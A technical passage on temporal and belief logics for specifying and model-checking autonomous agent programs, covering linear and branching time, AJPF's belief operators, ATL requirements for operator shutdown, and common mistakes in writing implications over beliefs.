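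His paper gives the same formulas two meanings. In the linear reading, □ and ◇ are about the one future that will occur. In the branching reading, □p means that p holds throughout all possible futures, and ◇p means that every possible future reaches p. "Sometime p" (◇p) and "not never p" (¬□¬p) are equivalent in the linear reading. In the branching reading, "sometime p" is AF p, while "not never p" is only EF p. At step 2, the robot with bad brakes is "not never" going to stop, but it may never stop.

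Lamport thought branching time suits nondeterministic algorithms, where a machine tries all possibilities at once and succeeds if any of them does. He preferred linear time for concurrent programs, because only one of the possible orders of events will occur.

Many concurrent programs work only if the scheduler is fair, meaning that it doesn't neglect any process forever. One such fairness condition is that a process that is infinitely often ready to run is eventually chosen, or ◇□¬ready ∨ ◇chosen. This formula contains ◇□, and Lamport's branching logic cannot express the condition.

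His second argument was about proofs. To prove that p eventually happens, he would often assume that p is always false and show that the program then makes p true. This method relies on ◇p ∨ □¬p, which is valid in the linear reading. In the branching reading, the same formula becomes AF p ∨ AG ¬p, which is false if p happens in some futures but not others.

Emerson and Halpern accepted Lamport's theorems but rejected his conclusion, because he had compared only two particular logics. CTL can express every linear formula built from □ and ◇ alone, including the fairness condition, if it also has an operator for "infinitely often" and allows Boolean combinations after A and E. They also said that Lamport had mistranslated the proof principle. The correct version, A(◇p ∨ □¬p), has one quantifier in front of the whole formula and is valid. They blamed the mistake partly on his use of the same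 symbols for both readings.

Their own case for branching time was about programs that have to keep options open. In one example, several processes serve keyboard terminals. A process that is waiting for a character may wait forever, or it may receive one and then request access to a shared resource. The specification should include both possibilities:

EG waiting ∧ EF requesting ∧ A(□ waiting ∨ ◇ requesting)

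The last part is the natural linear version. On its own, it also accepts a program in which every run goes on to request access, so a process can't simply wait. Such cases matter most when software generates a program from its specification, because the software may leave out any behaviour the specification doesn't require.

Emerson and Halpern considered linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since the engineer then usually wants properties that hold in all runs. Lamport had anticipated that someone would propose a logic with both linear and branching time. He called it misguided to think that a more expressive logic is always better, because the purpose of temporal logic is to hide irrelevant details, and he left out "next" because he considered it too expressive.

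### What checking costs

In *Modalities for Model Checking*, Emerson and Lei called the choice between linear and branching time a continuing controversy. By then, much of the debate was about how much computation model checking requires.

Checking CTL takes little computation because each part of a CTL formula is either true or false at each state. To evaluate EF off, a checker marks the states where off is true, then every state with a transition into a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no new states to mark. The robot meets AG EF off if every reachable state is marked. Other operators need similar passes over the state graph, so the running time is proportional to the size of the formula times the size of the graph.

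An LTL formula may be true of one run from a state and false of another, so the checker can't just mark states. It translates the negated formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement, then searches the state graph for a run the automaton accepts. The time is again proportional to the size of the graph, but the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. This may be tolerable, because the formula is usually short and the graph is usually the bigger problem. CTL* model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. Its checker can work from the inside out, treating what follows each A or E as an LTL problem and marking the states where the quantified formula holds.

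Branching logics have a further advantage for very large systems, where checkers calculate with whole sets of states at once. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, explain that a branching logic called the µ-calculus is convenient for this. CTL can be translated into a restricted part of the µ-calculus that can be checked in time linear in the size of the system.

According to *Linear vs. Branching Time* (Vardi, 1998), the dominant belief was that specifying is easier in LTL and verification is easier for CTL. Vardi came to argue for linear time. He considered CTL unintuitive, hard to use, and poorly suited to checking a system part by part or combining proof with testing. The argument from deleted runs helps to explain the last two objections. If an engineer has checked an agent against every possible input, placing it in a particular environment only removes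 some of its runs. Any LTL property that held for the agent therefore still holds in the combined system, but AG EF off may fail there. Testing produces single runs, and a single run can refute □¬collision but not EF off, since the robot might have reached off on a future that it didn't take.

For an agent, LTL is a good default for stating what must happen and what must never happen. To require that something stay possible, the engineer needs E.

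### A misplaced quantifier in AJPF

AJPF, the model checker for BDI agent programs, uses a linear language, LTL with atomic claims that can be about the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. But *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) includes a quantifier over runs in its definition of this language. For a program P, φ U ψ is true if "in all runs of P" there is a state where ψ holds and φ holds at every state before it. Negation is classical, so ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not.

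The robot with unreliable brakes stops on some runs and not on others. ◇ stopped is short for true U stopped, so the printed clause for U makes it false, and the clause for negation then makes ¬◇ stopped true. Under these clauses, ¬◇ stopped means that the robot never stops on some run, but in LTL it requires that the robot never stops on any run. The robot meets neither ◇ stopped nor ¬◇ stopped in LTL, because each is a requirement on all runs. The printed clauses can't give this result, because they always make exactly one of the two formulas true.

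The problem would be worse for "always". If □p is ¬◇¬p, then □p literally means that p holds throughout *some* run, so a single run without a collision would satisfy □¬collision.

Dennis and colleagues also define an operator R ("release"), from which one can derive □. Its clause has no quantifier over runs and reverses the usual order of the two arguments. In the usual order, □p is equivalent to false R p, but under the printed clause false R p can never be true. Nested formulas are also a problem because every run of P begins at the program's initial state. Read literally, a ◇ inside a □ would be evaluated from the beginning of the program instead of from the current step.

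The rest of the paper points to ordinary LTL. Dennis and colleagues state that the operators have "standard LTL semantics". They describe model checking as a search for a run that satisfies the negated property, and AJPF uses an automaton for the property, as LTL checkers do. That method makes sense only if the negation applies to one run at a time. Their later paper on rescue robots and satellites reprints the earlier clauses and again calls the semantics standard, so it is not independent evidence for the literal reading.

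The sensible interpretation is that "in all runs" applies once, to the whole formula. A user can test this by giving AJPF the formula ¬◇ stopped and a program that stops on only some runs. If the tool follows LTL, it will report a violation and return a run that stops. If AJPF's language is linear, it also can't express the property that a shutdown always remains possible (AG EF off).

### Who settles a branch

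Even AG EF off may be too weak for the robot's owner. Suppose that at each step the operator either presses the off button or doesn't, and the robot either obeys the button or ignores it. The robot switches off only if the operator presses and the robot obeys. EF off is true because the robot switches off in some future where both cooperate. AF off requires the robot to switch off eventually whatever either of them does, so it is false even if the robot always obeys, since the operator may never press the button.

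Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express requirements that are weaker than "in all futures" but stronger than "in some future". For example, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off means that the operator can act so that off eventually holds, whatever the robot does. Yadav and Sardina (2012) give the definition in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*. In each state, all agents choose a move at the same time, and their moves together determine the next state. A strategy for an agent is a function from the sequence of states so far to the agent's next move. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at a state if the agents in the group C have strategies such that φ holds on every run that can result, however the other agents move.

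Here are two designs for the robot's button:

| | The robot can ignore the button | The button cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| EF off | **true** | **true** |
| ⟨⟨operator, robot⟩⟩F off | **true** | **true** |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | false | **true** |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F off | false | false |
| AF off | false | false |

The designs differ only in the row for the operator alone. If C contains every agent, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is the same as E, and if C is empty, it is the same as A. An owner who wants the operator to be able to shut the robot down from every state therefore needs AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off. Both designs meet AG EF off, but only the one that cuts the power meets the stronger requirement.

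In ATL, a strategy can be any function from past states to moves, including one that the agent's program would never follow or one that depends on facts the agent cannot perceive. Yadav and Sardina restrict a BDI agent to strategies that its plans can produce. A plan in their logic has a condition, an action and a goal. The agent may take the action only if the condition holds and it still has that goal, and it must be carrying out one of its plans at every step. A formula also specifies which plans and goals the agents have.

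The example is a game with three locations in a row, A, B and C. The gold is at C and the depot is at B. The player starts at B and the opponent at A. The player can win in four moves: go right, pick up the gold, go left and drop it. To do this, it needs plans for moving, picking up and dropping. If the player has no plans for picking up gold, the opponent may win, even though the rules still allow the winning moves.

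An engineer can check the ATL formula both without restrictions and restricted to the agent's own plans and goals. If only the unrestricted formula is true, the task is physically possible but the program can't guarantee it. The remedy is then to add plans or goals, since better hardware would not help.

Yadav and Sardina simplify plans in two ways. First, each plan is a single action, whereas plans in real BDI languages can contain several steps and set further goals. Second, they describe a plan's condition as something the agent believes, but their definition requires it to be true in the actual state. An agent in this logic therefore never acts on a false belief, unlike the small robot, which stands still for an obstacle that has gone.

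## What "the agent believes" means in a formula

A belief operator has to allow for mistakes like the small robot's, so B p must sometimes be true when p is false, and false when p is true. Logicians define such an operator using possible worlds, where the agent believes p if p is true in every situation it considers possible. Tools that check agent programs use a simpler definition, under which the agent believes p if p is found in the program's belief store. A formula can be true under one definition and false under the other, and the tools reject some formulas that make sense to logicians.

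### Truth in every world the agent considers possible

In the possible-worlds definition, each state has a set of states, called worlds, that the agent considers possible there. B p is true at a state if p is true in every world in that set. The set may not include the actual state, so the agent can have false beliefs.

The designer of the model has to choose the sets. In the small robot's run, the five states can be numbered 0 to 4. Suppose the designer assumes that the sensor reports every change at once. In state 1 the obstacle has appeared but the reading has not arrived, so the robot's internal data are the same as in state 0. Anyone who trusts the sensor would conclude from those data that the system is in state 0. The data in states 3 and 4 also match each other, and from them the same person would conclude that the system is in state 3.

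| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | false | **true** | **true** | **true** | false |
| worlds the robot considers possible | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B obstacle | false | false | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| B ¬obstacle | **true** | **true** | false | false | false |
| states that fit the robot's data | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Know obstacle | false | false | **true** | false | false |

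These sets reproduce the robot's beliefs in the original table. The last two rows show the contrast with knowledge, which has the same definition as belief except that the designer may not leave out any state that fits the agent's data. The actual state always fits, so whatever the agent knows is true. On this run the robot knows about the obstacle only at step 2. At step 3 its belief is correct but is not knowledge, because the robot's data would be the same if the obstacle had gone.

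Logicians usually give belief four axioms, K, D, 4 and 5, and call the resulting logic KD45.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (B p ∧ B(p → q)) → B q | If the agent believes p, and believes that p implies q, it believes q | none |
| D | B p → ¬B ¬p | The agent never believes both p and not-p | there is at least one possible world |
| 4 | B p → B B p | If the agent believes p, it believes that it does | whatever is possible from a possible world is possible |
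| 5 | ¬B p → B ¬B p | If the agent does not believe p, it believes that it does not | possible worlds are all possible from one another |

There is also a rule that the agent believes every formula the logic can prove. The conditions for 4 and 5 together ensure that the agent has the same set of worlds in every world it considers possible. One non-empty set of worlds therefore describes everything a single agent believes at a moment.

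Knowledge adds the axiom Know p → p. KD45 has no such axiom for belief, but it does imply B(B p → p). To see why, take any world in the agent's set. If B p is true in that world, p is true throughout the set, and so in that world too. At step 4 the robot wrongly believes there is an obstacle, and it also believes that if it believes this, it is right. An agent in this logic can be mistaken but cannot suspect that one of its beliefs is. It can only allow for sensor errors by having no opinion. (Degrees of belief would give it another way, but they need a different logic.)

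### Beliefs about the future

The table works because "obstacle" is about a single moment. In that model, state 1 always follows state 0, so B X obstacle is true at step 0. The robot would believe an obstacle is about to appear, although it cannot sense the future. For temporal formulas to appear after B, each world needs its own futures.

In Rao and Georgeff's model, the agent considers certain trees possible at each moment, and B φ is true if φ is true at that moment in all of them. The set of trees can change from one moment to the next, so the agent can change its beliefs. The branches within a tree represent the courses of action open to the agent. The agent considers several trees possible when it does not know what the world is like.

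Suppose a robot has enough battery to try only one of two doors. One door leads to its dock and the other is locked, but the robot doesn't know which is which. In one tree the left door leads to the dock, and in the other the right door does. B EF docked is true because every tree has a branch on which the robot docks. But the robot doesn't believe of either door that it leads to the dock. An engineer who reads B EF docked as "the robot believes it can reach its dock" may expect more than the formula guarantees.

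In Rao and Georgeff's logic, goals and intentions also have sets of trees, with axioms K and D but not 4 and 5. Every tree that the agent considers possible must contain a goal tree, which is the same tree with some branches removed. If the agent has the goal that p be possible, it must therefore believe that p is possible. It doesn't have to want everything it believes will happen, because there may be further goal trees that it does not consider possible. A robot can have the goal of crossing a wet floor and believe that crossing will inevitably leave tracks, without having the goal of leaving tracks.

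### A recent logic of belief, preference and intention

*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) adds belief, preference and intention to CTL. Belief has the KD45 axioms and the possible-worlds definition. For preference and intention, the model instead gives each state a list of the propositions that the agent prefers or intends there. An agent that intends p and believes that p implies q need not intend q, but it must intend anything that it believes to be equivalent to p.

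One axiom connects all the operators. If an agent intends p, then it prefers p, believes that p is false now, and believes that p may come true (B EF p). So a robot that believes it is stopped cannot intend to be stopped, and an intention to keep things as they are needs a different formula.

Two further axioms connect belief and time:

- B AX p → B AX B p. If the agent believes that p will hold at the next step, it believes that it will then believe p.
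- B EX p → B EX B p. If the agent believes that p may hold at the next step, it believes that it may then believe p.

The AX axiom rules out a robot that expects a restart to wipe its memory. The EX axiom is harder to accept. Suppose a robot believes that someone may move behind a wall at the next step, and also believes that it has no sensor there. It should expect to have no belief about whether anyone is there, but under the axiom it must believe that it may come to believe that someone is.

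Cao claims that the system is sound, so that everything it proves is true in all models, and complete, so that it proves everything that is true in all models. As printed, it is not sound. One axiom reads

(ψ ↔ (φ ∧ EX ψ)) → (ψ → EG φ)

For example, a robot might always have power, be in service now, and go out of service for good at the next step. If φ means "in service" and ψ means "has power", then the equivalence and ψ are both true in the current state, but EG φ is false. A similar axiom for "until" fails in the same way. Both work as inference rules, which apply only when the equivalence is provable and therefore true in every state.

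The completeness proof has a deeper problem. Cao wants to show that every set of formulas that does not lead to a contradiction has a model. The infinite set AF docked, ¬docked, AX ¬docked, AX AX ¬docked, and so on is a counterexample. No robot satisfies the whole set, but any proof uses only finitely many of its formulas, and a robot that docks late enough satisfies those. A sound system therefore cannot derive a contradiction from the set. The system may still be complete for single formulas, but that needs a different argument. KD45 itself is much older and is not affected.

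### Logical omniscience

Suppose that q follows logically from p. Then the logic proves p → q, so the agent believes p → q, and by axiom K it believes q whenever it believes p. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however hard that consequence is to work out, which is called the problem of logical omniscience. A delivery robot that believes every distance on its map would also have a belief about which route through a thousand addresses is the shortest, even though its program might run for years without finding that route.

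The simplest reply is to keep the operator but interpret B p more weakly, as meaning that the agent's information implies p, whether or not the agent has drawn that conclusion. An investigator can use this reading to ask whether the robot had enough data to detect the obstacle, but not whether the robot acted on what it had concluded.

In awareness logics, the agent explicitly believes p if p is true in all its worlds and is also on a list of formulas the agent is aware of. The agent can therefore believe p without believing q if q is missing from the list. The logic does not determine what belongs on the list, so the designer has to decide.

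Other logicians admit impossible worlds, where p and p → q can both be true while q is false. An agent that considers such a world possible can believe p and p → q without believing q. The more of these worlds the designer admits, the less they explain, because an agent can then believe almost any collection of formulas.

One could also list the propositions that the agent believes, as Cao does for intentions. The agent then need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs, but it must still believe any formula logically equivalent to one it believes, because equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds.

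The most drastic response is to drop possible worlds and define belief as what the program has stored or can derive with its own rules, as AJPF does.

### Looking in the belief store

In AJPF, only an atomic fact such as human(5,5) may follow B. B_a f is true if f is a consequence of the agent's state according to the agent's programming language. For the language Gwendolen, Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, explains that f must be in the agent's belief base or the agent's rules must derive it. (The manual has the rules draw on the "goal base" here, apparently a slip for "belief base".)

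A rule consists of a conclusion and its conditions. One program in the manual controls a robot that searches a grid for rubble, and it contains this rule:

square_to_check(X,Y) :- possible_rubble(X,Y), ~no_rubble(X,Y)

The robot believes that it should check a square if the square may contain rubble and the robot cannot derive that it contains none. B square_to_check(5,5) can therefore be true even if the program has never stored that fact. But the agent believes only what it can derive using its rules, so it is not logically omniscient.

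AJPF has five other operators besides belief:

| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Goal_a f (AJPF: G) | f is one of agent a's current goals |
| I_a f | f is a goal of a, and a has selected a plan for it |
| ID_a f (typed ItD) | the action f is among the steps still waiting in one of a's intentions |
| A_a f (typed D) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a did it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment, which may be a simulation |

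Some of these operators have consequences that their names do not suggest. A_a f stays true after the action until another action changes the environment. Gwendolen drops an "achieve" goal when the agent believes it has reached it, so a robot that wrongly believes it is holding rubble can lose that goal while its gripper is empty. I applies to goals, while ID applies to single actions.

According to Dennis and colleagues, AJPF generally checks properties only at the end of a complete reasoning cycle, to save time. If a program adds and removes a belief within one cycle, checking a formula with "always" will not detect it.

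### No evidence as evidence of absence

In the rubble rule, a condition marked ~ holds when the program cannot derive what follows the sign. This is the closed-world rule, which treats anything the program cannot derive as false. When the same robot arrives at a square and does not believe that there is rubble, one of its plans stores no_rubble for that square. The robot then believes that there is no rubble, where before it only lacked a belief that there was some. This is reasonable if the camera always detects rubble, but a robot with a broken camera would record every square it visited as clear.

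The rescue robot that Dennis and colleagues verified uses a less cautious rule. It concludes that the area is empty if it believes that about every square in its belief base. A robot with no squares in its belief base meets this condition automatically, so it "believes" that the area is empty before it has moved.

An exercise in the manual shows the same effect. The rubble is at (5,5), and the robot initially believes that three squares may contain rubble. Dennis asks the reader to delete the belief about (5,5) and reports that the program still finishes. Under its rules, the robot is done when it has no squares left to check.

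### What the look-up leaves out

Only an atomic fact may follow B in AJPF, so it has no formulas for belief in a negation, a disjunction or a temporal formula, or for one agent's beliefs about another's. Dennis and colleagues chose this deliberately and call the operators "shallow", since agent languages typically do not implement a full logic of belief. None of the four KD45 axioms can be written in AJPF, because K and D have compound formulas inside B, and 4 and 5 have one B inside another.

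In a possible-worlds model, axiom D prevents an agent from having contradictory beliefs. Without it, a program may store both rubble(5,5) and no_rubble(5,5), which AJPF treats as unrelated names. Agents that collect information from several sources regularly run into such conflicts, and someone has to write the code that removes them. *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents*, by Eiter, Fink and colleagues, lists, among the abilities these agents need, detecting and removing inconsistencies, for instance by using what they know about the sources.

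The two definitions can also coincide. In the agent language GOAL, B φ is true if the belief base entails φ in an underlying logic, and φ may be compound. If that logic is classical, the belief base entails φ exactly when φ is true in every world where all the stored beliefs are true. The agent then considers exactly those worlds possible and is again logically omniscient. However, AJPF formulas still allow only atomic facts after B when AJPF checks a GOAL program.

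### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

| Formula | Meaning | In AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| ¬B p | the agent does not believe p | yes |
| B ¬p | the agent believes that p is false | only as a new atom |
| □B p | at every step, the agent believes that p is true then | yes |
| B □p | the agent believes now that p will always be true | only as a new atom |
| B p ∨ B q | the agent believes p, or it believes q | yes |
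| B(p ∨ q) | the agent believes that at least one of them is true | only as a new atom |

The formulas ¬B p and B ¬p differ when the agent has no opinion about p. Suppose the small robot's designer stops trusting the sensor to be prompt, and lets the robot consider both state 0 and state 1 possible at steps 0 and 1. Only one of these states has an obstacle, so the robot believes neither that there is an obstacle nor that there is none. By axiom D, B ¬p implies ¬B p, but this case shows that the converse fails. Dennis and colleagues mention in a footnote that the framework under AJPF distinguishes not believing something from believing that it is not so. To express the latter in a formula for AJPF, though, the engineer has to introduce a separate atom, such as no_obstacle.

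Neither □B p nor B □p implies the other. Suppose a robot checks a corridor at every step and always finds it clear, but has no view about later steps. Then □B clear is true and B □clear is false. If another robot believes at step 0 that the corridor will always be clear, but sees an obstacle at step 2, then B □clear is true at step 0 and □B clear is false there. Even the AX axiom in Cao's logic permits this change of mind, because it only makes the robot *believe* that it will keep its belief, and that belief can be false.

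The disjunctions differ when the agent has narrowed things down without settling them. A robot hears knocking and concludes that someone is trapped on the left or on the right. In some of its worlds the person is on the left, in the others on the right. B(left ∨ right) is true, but B left ∨ B right is false. (Conjunction causes no such trouble, since B(p ∧ q) is equivalent to B p ∧ B q in the possible-worlds definition.)

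AJPF's wildcard can hide the same difference. An underscore in an atom matches any value, so B human(_,_) is true only if there is a particular square where the robot believes there is a human. The formula can be misread as "the robot believes that there is a human somewhere". After the knocking, the robot does believe that, but the formula is still false.

### Testing □B ¬bad

For ordinary safety requirements, an engineer checks □¬bad. For an agent's decisions, Dennis and colleagues propose checking □B ¬bad, which they explain as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". That explanation fits □¬B bad, which is a different requirement.

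| The agent | □B ¬bad | □¬B bad |
|---|---|---|
| believes at every step that nothing bad is happening | **true** | **true** |
| never has an opinion, for instance because its sensor is unplugged | false | **true** |
| believes at some step that something bad is happening | false | false |

By axiom D, □B ¬bad implies □¬B bad. The converse fails for the agent with the unplugged sensor, so the explanation in words is weaker than the formula.

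It is not obvious which requirement the authors wanted. □¬B bad suits their main aim, which is to rule out choices that the agent believes to be unsafe. In the same discussion, however, they write that the agent believes it will avoid bad situations, which requires a positive belief. (In a footnote they offer B □¬bad as an alternative for agents that can have beliefs about time.)

AJPF's grammar allows □¬B bad but not □B ¬bad, because ¬bad is not atomic. The sample property in the manual is this weaker formula, for an agent called medic, and Dennis correctly explains it as the medic never believing "bad". The sample run visited 2,055 new states in 14 seconds and found no errors. The program printed in the manual has no plan or rule that adds the belief "bad", so the medic satisfies the property whatever it does, unless the environment reports something under that name.

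An engineer who wants the stronger requirement can add an atom, clear, and check □B clear. The result depends on when the program stores clear. If it stores clear only after a sensor reading shows that the area is safe, an agent with an unplugged sensor fails the check, as it should. But if it stores clear whenever the agent has no belief in "bad", as the rubble robot does with no_rubble, that agent still passes, as it did under the weaker requirement. □B clear is also false if the agent starts with an empty belief base, so the engineer may have to exempt the steps before the first reading.

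Requirements that something good happens do not have this weakness. Dennis and colleagues replace ◇good with ◇B good, which AJPF accepts without changes. An agent that never forms a belief passes □¬B bad but fails ◇B good, so checking both is an easy way to find a program that looks safe only because it forms no beliefs.

### Choosing a definition

Look-up belief is the better choice for questions about what a particular program did or will do. AJPF can evaluate it on the code itself, and the result points to a stored fact or a rule, which is also useful for explanations. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a BDI agent that makes a robot's high-level decisions, while machine learning handles narrower tasks such as classifying images. A separate component stores the sensor data, the beliefs formed from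 them and the plan that they triggered. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C instead of B. If the operator asks why, it can answer that its sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B. They recommend AJPF for checking such an agent, with properties like "eventually the agent believes it has reached its goal location". They had not yet built this design, so the paper shows what they considered practical but not how well it works.

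A set of possible worlds would not give the operator that answer, because a formula can be true in all of an agent's worlds even if no part of the program ever represented it. In that case, there is no record to report.

Possible worlds are more useful when the requirement is about uncertainty. Suppose the rover's readings show that one of two drums is leaking, but not which one. The rover should keep away from both. The natural condition is B(leak1 ∨ leak2), but a look-up of either leak on its own fails. The programmer can add an atom, one_leaks, but must also write the rules that connect it to leak1 and leak2, because the tool will not infer them. Requirements about several agents have the same problem. For example, a crane might be allowed to move only when it believes that the rover believes the area is clear. AJPF can check what each machine has stored, but it has no formula for the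 crane's belief about the rover's belief.

The possible-worlds definition has a drawback too, because someone has to supply the worlds. A running program doesn't contain a list of the situations it considers possible. The small robot's beliefs changed as soon as its designer trusted the sensor less. A proof about B in such a model therefore applies to the real agent only if the designer chose the worlds well.

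## How to read an implication over beliefs

The arrow in a belief requirement such as B obstacle → stopped means no more than material implication. The formula is false only at steps where the robot believes there is an obstacle but is not stopped, so it is equivalent to ¬B obstacle ∨ stopped. A robot without the belief therefore satisfies the formula whatever it does, even if it is driving towards a real obstacle.

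### Four implications on one run

In the small robot's run, there is an obstacle at steps 1 to 3. The robot believes there is one from step 2 on, and it is stopped from step 3 on. The last column gives the value at step 0 of □ applied to the whole implication.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4, repeating forever | With □ in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B obstacle → stopped | **true** | **true** | false | **true** | **true** | false |
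| B obstacle → ◇ stopped | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| B obstacle → obstacle | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | false | false |
| obstacle → B obstacle | **true** | false | **true** | **true** | **true** | false |

In plain English:

- □(B obstacle → stopped) means that the robot never moves while it believes there is an obstacle. It does so at step 2.
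- □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped) means that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it is stopped then or later. This holds.
- □(B obstacle → obstacle) means that the robot never believes in an obstacle that isn't there. It does so at step 4.
- □(obstacle → B obstacle) means that the robot never misses an obstacle. It misses one at step 1.

The last two formulas differ only in the order of their sides, but one rules out false alarms and the other misses. Everyday "if" often suggests "if and only if", which would require both formulas.

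An implication also keeps its meaning if we swap its sides and negate both. B obstacle → stopped is equivalent to ¬stopped → ¬B obstacle, or "if the robot is moving, it does not believe there is an obstacle". A program can therefore meet □(B obstacle → stopped) either by stopping the robot as soon as it forms the belief, or by not forming the belief while the robot is moving, for example by reading the obstacle sensor only when the robot is parked.

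### What "because" would add

Suppose the small robot's battery runs out at step 3. Obstacle, belief and movement have the same values at every step as before, so □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped) is still true, although the belief had nothing to do with the stop. "The robot stopped because it believed there was an obstacle" would be false, because it requires that the program used the belief in deciding to stop and, normally, that the robot would have kept moving without the belief. The second condition compares the actual run with one that didn't happen, whereas an LTL formula is true or false of a single run.

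The code of a BDI agent can supply some of the missing evidence. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) describe a program for a car that joins a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a professionally driven lead vehicle. The car asks the leader for permission to join. Once the leader agrees, the program tells the car's driver to change lanes manually. After the lane change, the program switches on automatic speed control and, when the car is close enough to the vehicle in front, automatic steering.

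This program selects the plan that starts the lane change only if the car believes that the leader has agreed, does not believe that it has already changed lane, and has no goal of adjusting its spacing. If no other plan starts a lane change, the belief that the leader has agreed is necessary for the action. An engineer can learn this by reading the plans, and confirm it by rerunning the program with the leader's message withheld. The belief is not sufficient, because the other conditions must hold too.

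### Where the box goes

The four implications can change their truth values if the box moves or disappears. These are the values at step 0 of the small robot's run:

| Implication | □ over the whole implication | No □ | □ over the "if" part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B obstacle → stopped | false | **true** | **true** |
| B obstacle → ◇ stopped | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| B obstacle → obstacle | false | **true** | **true** |
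| obstacle → B obstacle | false | **true** | **true** |

Without the box, all four implications are true, because all four "if" parts are false at step 0. Leaving out this box was the most common mistake Greenman and colleagues found in the formulas people wrote.

If the box covers only the "if" part, the first formula becomes □B obstacle → stopped, which means "if the robot believes at every step that there is an obstacle, it is stopped at step 0". If the robot lacks that belief at even one step of the run, the "if" part is false and the formula is true. It is easy to write this weaker formula by accident by leaving out the brackets in □(B obstacle → stopped), because □ usually applies only to what comes directly after it.

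Putting a box on each side of the implication does not fix the problem. □(p → q) implies □p → □q, the temporal counterpart of axiom K for belief, but the converse fails. On the robot's run, □B obstacle → □ stopped is true because the robot lacks the belief at step 0, which makes □B obstacle false. But □(B obstacle → stopped) is false because at step 2 the robot has the belief and is not stopped.

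A ◇ in the "if" part has a different effect. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated taxi that should choose to hit the least damaging obstacle when it cannot avoid a collision. The requirement combines implications of the form ◇p → ◇q under one outer □. In the first, p means that the taxi believes that a collision is unavoidable and that one of the obstacles would cause little damage, and q means that it has the goal of hitting such an obstacle.

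On its own, ◇p → ◇q allows q to come before p, so the taxi could adopt the goal at step 1, drop it, and form the belief at step 5. Under the outer box this is no longer possible, because □(◇p → ◇q) is equivalent to □(p → ◇q):

- Suppose □(◇p → ◇q) is true. At any step where p is true, ◇p is true as well, so q must be true then or later.
- Suppose □(p → ◇q) is true. If p is true now or at some later step, q is true at that step or after it, and so q is also still to come from now.

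The extra ◇ is therefore harmless here. But the requirement still has no deadline, so a taxi could first aim at the most damaging obstacle and adopt the right goal afterwards. The engineer could rule this out by adding a formula that forbids the goal of hitting a worse obstacle while p is true.

### Response and precedence

Two forms of requirement account for much of what engineers want to say with "if" and "only if".

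| | Form | For the car that wants to join |
|---|---|---|
| Response | □(p → ◇q) | □(B agreed → ◇ changes_lane): whenever the car believes the leader has agreed, it changes lane then or later |
| Precedence | ¬q W p | ¬changes_lane W B agreed: the car does not change lane before it believes the leader has agreed |

A car that receives the leader's agreement but never changes lane violates the response requirement and meets the precedence requirement. A car that changes lane without ever receiving the agreement violates the precedence requirement but meets the response requirement. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, has a "leads to" operator for expressing response requirements. Kamali and colleagues used it to check that the neighbouring vehicle always eventually makes room after a request to join.

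The formula ¬changes_lane W B agreed restricts the car only until it first believes agreed. After that, the car may change lane at any time, even if it has since dropped the belief. The formula □(changes_lane → B agreed) is stricter because it requires the car to have the belief at every lane change.

This can matter in a platoon. In the design by Kamali and colleagues, if the joining car takes too long to confirm that it has joined, the leader stops waiting and has the gap closed. If the car then changed lane, relying on the old agreement, it might have no room. The stricter formula prevents this only if the program drops the belief when the agreement lapses.

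### A lane change before the agreement

Kamali and colleagues begin with a requirement in English, that a vehicle must only start changing lane once it has received the leader's confirmation. With shorter names, their formula for it is

□(Goal join → (¬changes_lane W B agreed))

The formula means that from any step at which the car has the goal of joining, it does not change lane until it believes that the leader has agreed. If it never believes this, it never changes lane. The outer box makes the restriction start again at every step where the car has the goal, so the restriction also covers a car that loses the belief while it still has that goal.

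They then print a second formula, which they call an instance of the first for a car that never receives the agreement:

□(Goal join ∧ ¬B agreed) → □¬changes_lane

The first box now covers only the "if" part. The formula means that if the car has the goal at every step and never believes the leader has agreed, it never changes lane. Here is a run on which the car changes lane first and receives the agreement later:

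| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2, repeating forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal join | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| B agreed | false | false | **true** |
| changes_lane | false | **true** | false |

The weak-until formula is false because the car changes lane at step 1 without the belief. The printed instance is true because the car has the belief at step 2. This makes the "if" part false, so the formula does not restrict what happened at step 1.

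The instance can be true even if the agreement never comes. Suppose the car changes lane at step 1 and gives up its goal at step 2. It doesn't have the goal at every step, so the "if" part is again false. But this run violates Kamali and colleagues' English sentence, under which a vehicle that never believes it has confirmation never starts to join.

They do not present the two formulas as equivalent. They write that weak until could also express their later properties, but that they give particular instances for brevity. Four of those properties have the same form as the instance. Under one of them, a car that never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front never switches to automatic steering. The tool's grammar, as Fernandes and colleagues list it, has no weak until, but an engineer can write p W q as (p U q) ∨ □p.

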